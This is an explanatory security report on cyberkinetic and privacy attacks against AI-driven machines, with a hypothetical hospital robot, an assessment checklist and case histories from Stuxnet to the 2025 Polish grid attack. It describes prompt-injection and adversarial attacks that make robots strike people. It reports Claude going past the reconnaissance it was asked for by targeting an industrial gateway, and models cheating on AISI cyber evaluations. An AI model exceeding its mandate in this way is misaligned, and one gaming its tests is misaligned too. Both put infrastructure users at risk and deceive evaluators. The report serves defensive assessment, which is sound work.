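# Cyberkinetic and privacy-compromising attacks on AI-driven systems: how they work, how to test for them and how to limit them

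## What the two kinds of attack are

A cyberkinetic attack works through computers, software or models and causes physical damage, injury, death or environmental harm. A privacy-compromising attack makes an AI system reveal its training data, its users' data or the model itself. The first idea comes from work on protecting power stations, waterworks and other machinery, and the second comes from machine learning research. Both apply to robots, cars and medical devices that run on AI models, because these machines can hurt the people around them and often hold information about those people.

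Cyberattacks with physical effects are older than today's AI. In 2000, after a council in Queensland, Australia, refused him a job, a man broke into the controls of its sewage system and released more than 264,000 litres of raw sewage over three months. "The Dawn of Kinetic Cyber" (Scott Applegate, in NATO CCD COE's *5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings*, 2013) describes this attack and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Both attacks sent harmful commands to working equipment. A machine steered by an AI model has a further weakness, because an attacker can change what it does by changing what its cameras capture or what text it processes, without breaking into its computers.

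### How far "cyberkinetic" reaches

Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, defines a cyber-kinetic attack in PostQuantum's *The World of Cyber-Physical Systems & Rising Cyber-Kinetic Risks*, using wording he dates to 2003. The attack targets a cyber-physical system, in which software reads sensors and drives machinery. It directly or indirectly causes damage, injury, death or environmental impact "solely through the exploitation of vulnerable information systems and processes". Applegate defined "kinetic cyber" in 2013 in nearly the same words, including "solely", but left out environmental impact. It is hard to tell who wrote the definition first. Applegate's reference list does not name Ivezic, and in an undated essay, PostQuantum's *Cyber-Kinetic Attacks*, Ivezic introduces the term as new and writes from "the cusp of a new millennium", which would date the essay before 2003.

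The definition usefully separates harmful attacks from nuisances. Ivezic's example of an attack that is only cyber-physical is a customer who hacks a smart meter to lower the electricity bill. The attack reaches a physical device, but nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks. However, the word "solely" in the definition is a problem.

Suppose someone puts a sticker on a stop sign and a car's vision model reads it as a speed-limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards body NIST, lists this misreading among the well-known effects of altered images, along with self-driving cars swerving into oncoming lanes. If the car then enters a junction and hits someone, the model's mistake led to the injury. But the attacker used a printed sticker and entered no information system, so on a strict reading the harm did not come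 solely through one. The attack also doesn't fit the neighbouring category in Ivezic's scheme, the physical-cyber attack, which starts in the physical world and does its damage in the digital one. In that kind of attack, someone might tamper with a sensor until it can no longer send accurate data, whereas the car's camera still sends an accurate picture of a sign with a sticker on it. Ivezic's scheme has no category for an attack that starts in the physical world, passes through software and ends in the physical world.

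A defender of the definition could answer that the vision model is itself a vulnerable information system, which the sticker exploits. But then "solely" excludes very little, and Applegate's own cases do not fit the word easily. He describes a 2008 prank in Łódź, Poland, as the first cyber attack to cause injuries directly. A 14-year-old rewired a television remote control to switch the points of the city's tramway, derailing four vehicles and causing minor injuries to more than a dozen passengers. The home-made transmitter worked from within range of the track, much as a sticker works from within view of a camera.

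Recent demonstrations with robots support the same conclusion. At a Taiwanese security conference in 2026, researchers from VicOne showed a robot dog a picture of a smiling woman, to which it had learned to respond with a heart gesture. When they laid a flyer with bold words about combat over the picture, the dog raised its fists, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. At the Black Hat USA conference the same year, presenters got a robot dog to attack a person just by talking to it, a technique called "Kinetic Prompt Injection" (Antipov, 2026, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*).

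An assessor who followed the strict wording would leave out such attacks, which include some of the easiest ways to make a machine do harm. From here on, this report therefore uses "cyberkinetic" in the wider sense given in the opening sentence. The attack must work through the machine's computers, software or models, but the means may be a sticker, a sign or a spoken sentence. Cutting a robot's brake cable does not meet this condition, so it counts as ordinary sabotage.

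### What counts as a privacy compromise

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on AI by the property the attacker breaks. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system when they need it. An attack on integrity makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise causes "unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information", which includes details of the training data and of the model's weights or architecture. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the architecture is the plan of how they fit together. Someone who has both can run a working copy, so stealing a model is a privacy compromise even if the model contains no personal information. In traditional computer security, a leak of either the training data or the model would be a breach of confidentiality, but researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend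 to use "privacy" for both, as Vassilev and colleagues do.

Generative systems, which write text or make images, can also leak the hidden instructions a developer gives the model, information from users' conversations, and the contents of files or accounts connected to the model.

This definition's boundary is also open to dispute, because Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional attacks on the platforms that host AI to older taxonomies. Their scheme covers a model that recites a patient's record but not an unsecured database that exposes the same record, even though the patient loses the same privacy in both cases. When judging a whole machine, it makes more sense to treat the AI system as the model together with the services that feed, store and update it, and to count a leak from any of them.

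One definition classifies attacks by their physical effects and the other by the information they expose, so a single attack can meet both. In NIST's scheme the stop-sign sticker is an attack on integrity, and whether it is also cyberkinetic depends on how the car responds.

### A delivery robot and its control loop

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, a hospital robot that carries medicines and samples between wards. It weighs 100 kg and moves at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It has cameras, and its planner is a language model that turns a request such as "take this to ward 6" into a series of steps. The maker sends updates from its cloud service. Another model, trained on patient records, ranks the deliveries by urgency. At full speed the robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 100 × 1.5² = 112.5 joules, about what it would gain by falling 11.5 centimetres.

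Much of this already exists. Security Affairs describes the TUG, Aethon's hospital robot, which navigates using a built-in map and sensors and exchanges signals over Wi-Fi with lifts, automatic doors and fire alarms.

Like other cyber-physical systems, the robot runs on a control loop. A sensor takes a reading, a controller compares it with the goal and picks a command, and an actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, carries out the command. This changes the physical process, which alters the next reading. For example, the robot's camera records a corridor with a trolley in it, the software locates the trolley and chooses a lower speed, the motors slow the wheels, and the camera takes a new picture from the robot's new position. An error at any step affects the steps that follow. If pictures reach the controller half a second late, a robot at full speed travels 0.75 metres on old information.

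NIST's 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes, lists incidents that affect this loop at different points. An attacker can block or delay data, change commands or alarm thresholds, send operators false readings, or interfere with the safety systems that protect human life. False readings are a particular problem because they can hide a changed command from operators who would otherwise step in.

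AI models can sit at several places in the loop. On the robot, the vision model is between the sensor and the controller, and the planner is part of the controller. The urgency model is outside the fast loop and supplies the loop's goals. Industrial plants are usually more cautious, judging by *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with eight other agencies. Close to the equipment, some programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the computers that switch pumps, valves and motors, run small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep a process in a known safe state. Further from the equipment, models warn operators of faults and forecast when maintenance will be needed. Language models typically run in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

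The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The invented robot's design comes close to going against that advice, because its language model helps decide where the 100 kg machine goes next. Unless something independent checks the plan, very little prevents a bad output from moving the robot.

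### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

An attacker can act at either of two stages in a model's life. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. In what Vassilev and colleagues call deployment, the finished model handles new inputs. Someone with access to the training stage can add false examples, change labels, or alter the weights or the code, and the harm appears later, when the robot is already working in the corridor. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It usually requires the attacker to act at both stages, first to plant the behaviour and then to show the trigger. The sticker attack and attempts to extract private data from a finished model require only the second stage.

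The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the timing of the attack. An attacker with black-box access can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs, while one with white-box access can see its internal parameters. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well, and call an attacker who has the parameters but not the data a grey-box attacker. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. Testers still assume white-box access to see how a system holds up in the worst case.

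Knowledge of a model and power over it are separate things, as four people around the delivery robot illustrate.

| Person | What they know of the models | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor in the corridor | Only how the robot reacts (black-box) | What the cameras see |
| Staff member with an account | Replies to requests (black-box) | The text that the planner reads |
| Thief with a copy of the vision model | Its weights and architecture (white-box) | Nothing on the robot itself |
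| Intruder in the maker's cloud | Possibly everything | Updates to every robot |

### Why the two attacks belong in one assessment

The intruder in the last row could both copy the patient-record model and send the robots a harmful update. Real robots have had this kind of shared entry point. CISA's 2022 advisory *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* described five flaws in the server that controls the TUG robots. One let an attacker without a login connect to the server and take control of robots, and another let the same attacker collect users' scrambled passwords. The Hacker News (2022) pointed out that a takeover could delay medication and lab samples. Aethon fixed the flaws in a new software version, and CISA knew of no public exploit targeting them.

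Later findings repeat the pattern. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch through its cameras and steer it without a password. The Spanish cybersecurity agency that published the flaw knew of no fix. The same round-up describes how a researcher used a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum to control another and, on models with the necessary hardware, to access its live camera and map of the home.

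Companion robots from Energize Lab had a similar weakness at the level of the language model. According to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations and rewrite the memory of a reporter's robot, which then told the reporter that the Earth was flat. Azdoufal altered only that robot, but he warned that the whole fleet could be changed in the same way. All these cases come from researchers who were looking for flaws. The cases show that one weakness can expose both data and control, but not how often criminals exploit such weaknesses.

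A second connection is that stealing a model can help an attacker cause physical harm. The visitor who wants a sticker that makes the robot's vision model overlook a person, but has only black-box access, must test each new design in the hospital, in view of the staff. With a stolen copy of the model, the visitor can test thousands of designs at home, use the weights to calculate which change to the picture pushes the model fastest towards the mistake, and bring only the best design to the hospital. Vassilev and colleagues make the general point that access to the parameters, code or data can be crucial to these stronger attacks even for someone who cannot modify any of them. The copy does not guarantee success, since a design that works on a screen may fail under hospital lighting.

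Stolen data can also simply help attackers plan. CISA and its partner agencies warn that a plant which gathers its operating data in one place for AI gives attackers material for "a more targeted engineering impact". The robot's delivery logs and maps would show when each corridor is crowded and which doors open for the robot. Deleting the logs may not be enough, because the agencies note that measurements which normally lose their value quickly can persist in statistical form in a model trained on them.

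The two kinds of attack overlap only partly. If an outsider can tell that a certain patient's record was in the training data, that matters to the patient even if the robot never moves. A sticker can stop the robot without revealing anyone's diagnosis. Each attack therefore needs its own tests, and the reason to plan them together is how organisations set priorities. According to NIST, OT security teams typically put integrity and availability first and confidentiality after them, with safety as an overarching concern. That order suits a pump whose temperature readings are of no use to a thief. For the delivery robot, it would leave the vision model's file among the last things to protect, although the visitor with the sticker needs a copy of that file more than anything else.

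## How an intrusion becomes physical damage

Breaking into the computers that run a machine does not in itself harm the machine. To cause serious damage on purpose, an attacker generally has to complete five stages:

1. gain access to the control system;
2. learn how the physical process works;
3. issue harmful commands, or falsify the readings that lead to them;
4. hide the effect from the operators;
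5. defeat the safety equipment that would otherwise stop the process.

The order can vary, and a crude attack may need only some of the stages. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, divide the same work into two phases. In the first, the attacker breaks in and collects information. In the second, the attacker designs an attack for a specific installation, tests it on similar equipment and carries it out. Many intruders never go beyond spying, which is often worth more to them than sabotage.

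Access alone rarely destroys anything because engineers configure each control system around its own process. An attacker who can change hundreds of settings still has to know which one takes the process outside its safe range, how far to move it and for how long. A random change is more likely to stop the equipment than to damage it, so Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process in a planned way. Most equipment is safe when it stops, but a stoppage is dangerous when the equipment heats homes in winter. A spy may also cause a fault by accident, because merely scanning an industrial network can make communication cards fail.

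### An insider who knew the pumps

Vitek Boden, who attacked the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, in 2000, had knowledge that outsiders lack because he had spent about two years as site supervisor for the contractor that installed the system's controls. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how he drove around the district at least 46 times with stolen radio equipment and a computer that impersonated a pumping station. This gave him access to the radio network that linked 142 stations. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. On the last night he disabled the alarms at four stations.

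The attack broke no major equipment, but it spilled 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. That is about 2.3% of the 35 million litres the system treated on an average day. Applegate's lower figure of 264,000 litres, which *History of Cyber-Kinetic Incidents and Research* also gives, may be a unit error, since 264,000 US gallons is about one million litres. The council had no cybersecurity defences or procedures, and its staff at first blamed installation errors. An investigator exposed the false messages by renumbering the real pumping station 14, so any message still signed "14" had to be fake. Boden then switched to another station's number.

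According to the same history, a group with ties to Syria reached hundreds of PLCs controlling the chemicals at an unnamed water plant in 2016, but apparently knew too little about the process to cause mass casualties.

### Commands that broke machines

In the Aurora generator test of March 2007, engineers in Idaho working for the US Department of Homeland Security examined whether commands alone could wreck a 27-ton diesel generator. A generator connected to a power grid has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. If a breaker disconnects it briefly and reconnects it out of step, the grid wrenches the rotor back into line. The engineers made this happen repeatedly by sending commands to the digital relay that controlled the generator's breaker. The relay acted before the generator's protection could respond, and within minutes the machine was smoking and ruined.

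The engineers owned the generator and knew its settings, so they did not need to gain access or learn the process, and they had no operators to deceive. The test therefore provides little evidence of how hard a real attack would be. It is unrelated to Operation Aurora, an espionage campaign against Google and other companies that Google disclosed in January 2010.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the clearest case of an attack that went through all five stages. The control network at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant had no internet connection, so the worm probably reached the plant's PLCs on USB sticks. Its makers knew the plant well enough to make the harmful code run only where it found the matching arrangement of motor drives. It then raised the drives' frequency from about 1,064 to 1,410 hertz. The stress on a spinning rotor grows with the square of its speed, so this multiplied the stress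 by (1,410 ÷ 1,064)², or about 1.76. Meanwhile, the worm played recorded normal readings back to the operators.

An earlier version also attacked the safety stage. Ralph Langner, a German control-system engineer, concluded in a 2013 analysis that it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges while giving false readings to the system meant to relieve that pressure. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from inspectors' counts that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. The operators' monitoring failed as a defence at Natanz because the readings on their screens no longer came from the machines.

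### Cutting off power and heat

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the operators' screens at three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations. Roughly 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The attackers had spent months in the companies' office networks, where they collected logins for remote access to the control systems. That access required no second proof of identity. The attackers didn't try to hide the switching from staff, some of whom watched the cursor move, but they did try to slow the recovery by wiping computers, flooding a call centre with calls and corrupting the firmware (built-in software) of devices that connected the control rooms to the substations.

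The attackers mainly ruined these communication devices. The generators and large transformers survived, and crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The same attack would have caused a longer outage at a company that no longer had staff who could do this.

In January 2024, attackers used FrostyGoop, malware that researchers made public later that year, to cut off heat to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for almost two days in freezing weather. They had entered the heating company's network months earlier, probably through a flaw in a router. They replaced the firmware on the heating controllers with an older version that lacked monitoring, so the operators could not see what the controllers were doing. They then sent commands in Modbus, an industrial protocol with no built-in way to verify the sender. The controllers reported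 wrong measurements, and the system pumped cold water to the buildings. As far as is publicly known, no machinery broke, and the danger came from the weather.

### Attacks on the safety equipment

A second attack in Ukraine, on 17 December 2016, came closer to damaging the grid. The attackers used Industroyer, malware that can send commands directly to grid equipment, to open breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributes this attack and the 2015 one to Sandworm, a group commonly linked to Russian military intelligence.

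Industroyer also contained a tool for disabling protection relays, which disconnect a power line before a fault can damage it. Joe Slowik, an analyst who re-examined the malware in 2019, argued that the attackers wanted the relays off when engineers hurried to reconnect the lines by hand. Reconnecting them without that protection could have turned a short outage into lasting damage. The tool failed because its makers mishandled the relays' network addresses. Slowik inferred this purpose from the code, but it explains why the attackers included a tool that the blackout did not require.

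Safety controllers are separate from the controllers that run a process, and their only function is to bring the process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. In 2017 attackers loaded malware called Triton into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They got in through an engineering computer that could reach the controllers, and a key switch on the controllers had been left in a position that allowed changes. In August some of the controllers detected a fault that the malware had caused and shut the plant down, as designed. Nothing broke, and investigators found the malware while looking into the shutdown. A similar shutdown in June had been mistaken for an ordinary fault.

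Nobody outside the group knows what it planned to do next. Through the safety controllers, it could have caused more shutdowns, or left the plant unprotected while it pushed the process to a dangerous level. Two years earlier, Assante and Lee had warned that putting safety systems on the operations network greatly reduces an attacker's work.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, describes how they got into the farms through internet-facing firewalls that required no second proof of identity. They then used default passwords to get into many of the remote terminal units, which carry readings and commands between a farm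 and the grid operator. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware into some units and deleted all the files on others.

The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but electricity production continued because it did not depend on these units. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt production, though losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* adds that attackers with deeper knowledge of individual sites could have used this kind of access to affect operations. In terms of the five stages, the attackers had gained access at many sites but had apparently not learned enough about each one.

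At the large plant, the attackers released a wiper, software that destroys data. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the different wiper used at the manufacturing company. That wiper overwrote only parts of each file, apparently to save time, but this took longer than overwriting everything.

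The attackers got further at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces their route from a compromised wind farm through a private mobile network to a plant controller that still had its factory password. The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week. On 29 December they put its PLCs into stop mode, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, and set new passwords to keep the staff out. The staff reset the PLCs and loaded backups while the attackers were still in the network. Customers never lost heat, and the only device known to be beyond repair was the controller the attackers had entered through, which they sabotaged to cover their tracks.

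This attack almost went unnoticed. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, maintenance was under way, so the plant blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake and reported it only for information. In January, the Polish government's *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) said there had been no blackout "or other negative consequences", and the public did not learn of the turbine shutdown until August.

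Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and hijacked routers used in the first set of attacks largely matched those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. ESET attributes the wiper at the large plant to Sandworm with medium confidence, because the wiper and the way the attackers spread it resemble Sandworm's earlier work. Dragos names Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with moderate confidence. In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Russia denies carrying out such operations.

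The findings may be compatible, since one group could have supplied the access and another the wiper. Nobody has published direct evidence of such a handover. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in and says another group may have prepared the way for Sandworm. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part, and its follow-up does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone.

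### Reports that did not hold up

Some well-known incidents probably do not belong in the record. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives the original account of the incident in Oldsmar, Florida. In February 2021, an operator at the town's water plant saw the cursor move and the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, rise from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back. Officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water, and the plant had alarms for dangerous levels.

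The laboratory, relying on public accounts, treated the event as an attack. In 2023 Oldsmar's former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar is therefore better evidence of how a slow process and an attentive operator can prevent harm than of how attackers behave.

The alleged Siberian pipeline explosion of 1982 has even less evidence to support it. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that the CIA had let the Soviet Union steal sabotaged control software, which then caused an enormous blast. Thomas Rid, a political scientist who examined the story, found no Soviet or Western reports from the time that confirmed it. A former KGB officer from the region remembered only a smaller explosion that year, which he blamed on poor construction. The CIA did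 plan to pass faulty technology to Soviet buyers, but that does not prove that any of it destroyed a pipeline.

In 2011, early reports blamed Russian hackers for a broken water pump in Springfield, Illinois. Federal investigators found no evidence of an intrusion, and the suspicious login from Russia came from a contractor who was on holiday there.

Staff have also made the opposite mistake, taking real attacks for ordinary faults at Maroochy, the Saudi plant and the smaller Polish one. A count of known attacks can therefore wrongly include cases like Oldsmar and miss attacks that nobody recognised.

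### Whether such attacks are rare and worth the cost

Rid made the best-known sceptical case in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, published as an article in 2012 and a book in 2013. He argued that an act of war must be violent and political and serve a purpose, and that no cyberattack had met all three conditions. In his view, the attacks people called cyberwar were sabotage, espionage or subversion. With Peter McBurney, he also argued that the most destructive cyberweapons need so much intelligence about one target that they are of little use against another.

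Jon Lindsay concluded in 2013 that Stuxnet required the resources of powerful states and only briefly slowed Iran's enrichment. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied Russian operations in Ukraine, argued in 2021 that attackers must trade off speed, strength of effect and control, because a stronger attack takes longer to prepare and is more likely to go wrong.

Stuxnet and an attack on an unnamed German steelworks are the only attacks generally accepted as real that clearly wrecked heavy industrial equipment. Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported in 2014 that intruders had entered the steelworks through its office network and caused failures that prevented a normal shutdown of a blast furnace, resulting in massive damage. Khouzestan Steel in Iran may be a third case. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video in 2022 that appeared to show molten metal spilling inside a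 mill, but the company said it had prevented structural damage.

In Ukraine, too, missiles and drones did far more damage than a cyberattack, and for far longer. In October 2022 Sandworm caused an outage at a substation just as Russia was beginning mass missile strikes on the grid. But the comparison with conventional force applies to a state already at war. A missile strike on a Polish power plant would have been an open attack on a NATO member, whereas the sabotage of December 2025 led to sanctions and a dispute over who had done it.

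The skill and effort such attacks require also depend on the effect the attacker wants. Destroying centrifuges took exceptional knowledge, but stopping a turbine in Poland took a factory-default password and a week of exploration. A 14-year-old injured tram passengers in Łódź with a converted remote control. Documented deaths remain rare, but an attack can contribute to one without breaking any machinery. A London hospital trust said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test result, during a ransomware attack on the laboratory company Synnovis, had contributed to a patient's death.

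It is harder to establish how rare the attacks are. *History of Cyber-Kinetic Incidents and Research* maintains that many go unreported, but unreported cases cannot be checked. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) noted that no comprehensive public collection of incidents existed even for that one industry. It is reasonable to conclude that confirmed physical destruction is rare and that short interruptions are more common. It is unknown how many interruptions are mistaken for ordinary faults.

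### The five stages for the delivery robot

The sceptical case is less reassuring about the hospital's delivery robot than about a power plant. An attacker who wants to study the robot may be able to buy the same model. If the language-model planner accepts the attacker's instruction, it also works out the steps, so the attacker needs to know less about the machine. And a former employee with a grudge, like Boden, doesn't have the option of using missiles instead.

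An attacker has less need to hide the effect, because a collision happens so quickly. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot reaches a person three metres away in two seconds, while the staff at Oldsmar would have had at least a day to respond. Safety equipment that works without human help therefore has to provide most of the protection.

The last column of the table is for the assessor's own findings. A "no" there needs a test result or a design document to support it.

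| Stage | Question about the delivery robot | Case to compare | Answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | Who can reach the cameras, the planner, the wireless network or the update service, and does any account still have its factory password? | Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | |
| Learn the process | Could an attacker study an identical robot, copy the maps and logs, or let the planner work out the steps? | Maroochy, 2000 | |
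| Issue or falsify commands | Which single command, update or false reading could drive 100 kg into a person at full speed? | Stuxnet, 2010 | |
| Hide the effect | Would staff notice a wrong route or speed if the robot's own display showed normal readings? | Lviv heating, 2024 | |
| Defeat the safety equipment | Can the software that plans routes also change or switch off the speed limit, the obstacle sensors or the emergency stop? | Triton, 2017 | |

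## How capable an attacker to plan for

Of the five stages, learning how the physical process works has stopped the most attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) illustrates this with cases from the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 incidents. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder forced open refrigeration valves, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. But ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, never carried out an attack. An error in its target check made it delete itself, and its function for raising chlorine levels only added text to a settings file.

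AI models can explain industrial equipment and write the code to attack it. Assessors therefore can't assume as safely as they once could that few people have both the knowledge and the motive to wreck a particular machine.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal large amounts of data from Mexican government organisations. In January, the attacker got into the office network of one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. Claude did most of the technical work, including writing a 17,000-line program for exploring and exploiting the network and revising it whenever something failed.

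The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and had asked Claude only to gather information about the office network. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant's equipment and its office computers. Without being asked, it recognised the gateway as a possible route into the OT and rated it a valuable target. This took hours, and Dragos says the same work usually takes considerably longer by hand. Claude then studied the vendor's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them on the login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the OT.

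Claude identified what the gateway was for, but the attempt failed at the login page. An attacker who got past it would still have had to work out which pumps and valves mattered and how to misuse them, and the attempt doesn't show whether Claude could have helped with that. Help Net Security's conclusion that the model supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose absence had kept such attacks rare therefore goes further than the evidence.

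### Attacks on US infrastructure in 2026

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. It describes attackers who search the internet for poorly protected Siemens controllers in the United States and use AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses. The scripts look like ordinary monitoring software and can read or change a controller's data and program. The most targeted sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. Some of the targeted models are safety controllers.

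The agencies judge that the activity is probably reconnaissance, intended to develop the attackers' capabilities and prepare for later disruption. They do not say who is responsible. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, as calling the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and reports his view that the second half would take little effort. ZionSiphon is a reason to doubt that view, because its developers wrote working code to spread it through USB sticks but failed to write working code to do the damage.

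Two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns and that officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin also cites a report in *The Telegraph* that Iran-backed hackers prompted a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider electricity supply.

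It is unclear whether AI played any part in the water attacks. The AI-written scripts target a type of device that was central to those attacks, but this does not show that the attackers used them. Attackers can also work without such scripts. US agencies have been tracking a campaign since at least March that they believe is linked to Iran. In that campaign, the attackers connected to exposed controllers with the manufacturer's configuration software. Help Net Security reports that they copied project files and changed the values on operators' screens.

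The evidence of AI use is stronger for break-ins to office and cloud systems. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) that attackers had been running largely automated campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as a presidential order requires. The warning describes AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own next steps, working from reconnaissance through to data theft. The signs of attack it lists mostly involve login systems, web applications and cloud accounts. The FBI named neither the victims nor the culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

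### Less skill required, but no new capability

Dragos concluded from Monterrey and its other investigations that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS [industrial control system] or OT-specific capabilities". Three months later, the five agencies said AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop working attack scripts for industrial control systems.

Both statements can be true because they use different baselines. Dragos compared the attack with what skilled attackers could already do, and the techniques used in Monterrey were publicly documented. The agencies considered how much an attacker must know to use such techniques. Dragos also says that attackers need less knowledge of OT as AI tools improve. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water sector's information-sharing body,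 likewise finds no new methods "yet" but a larger pool of capable attackers. The chance that somebody attempts a competent attack on a water plant has risen, although the worst possible attack may be no worse than before.

The agencies' claim also covers only scripts, which help an attacker get into a controller and change what it does. Neither the agencies nor Dragos describes a real attack in which someone used a model to work out how to damage a particular plant. But Dragos made its judgement in May 2026, and attackers have had stronger models since.

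### Tests on industrial targets

A study that Frenos released in October 2026 covers the planning of an attack. Frenos sells security testing for OT, so it benefits when operators are worried. According to Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, it gave ten unnamed models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a set objective. In 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan, the results varied widely:

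| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Three most successful models | About 90% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run privately, out of the developer's sight.

An attacker with a good plan can still fail to carry it out. The Monterrey attacker had a sensible target and a way to approach it, but no working password. The lower scores are still less reassuring than they look, because a failed plan sets off no alarm and the attacker can ask again. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 36.2% of the time would produce at least one good plan in five attempts with a probability of 1 − 0.638⁵, or about 89%. The attacker would still have to pick out the good plan, which takes some of the knowledge the model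 was supposed to replace.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out attacks on simulated networks. One of these, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

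The simulation was easier than a real plant because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and noisy behaviour carried no penalty. In July, AISI also reported finding models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. A shortcut that works only because of how a test is built would not help a real attacker. The result shows that a model can complete an industrial attack in an undefended simulation, but gives little idea of how often one would succeed against a plant with alert staff.

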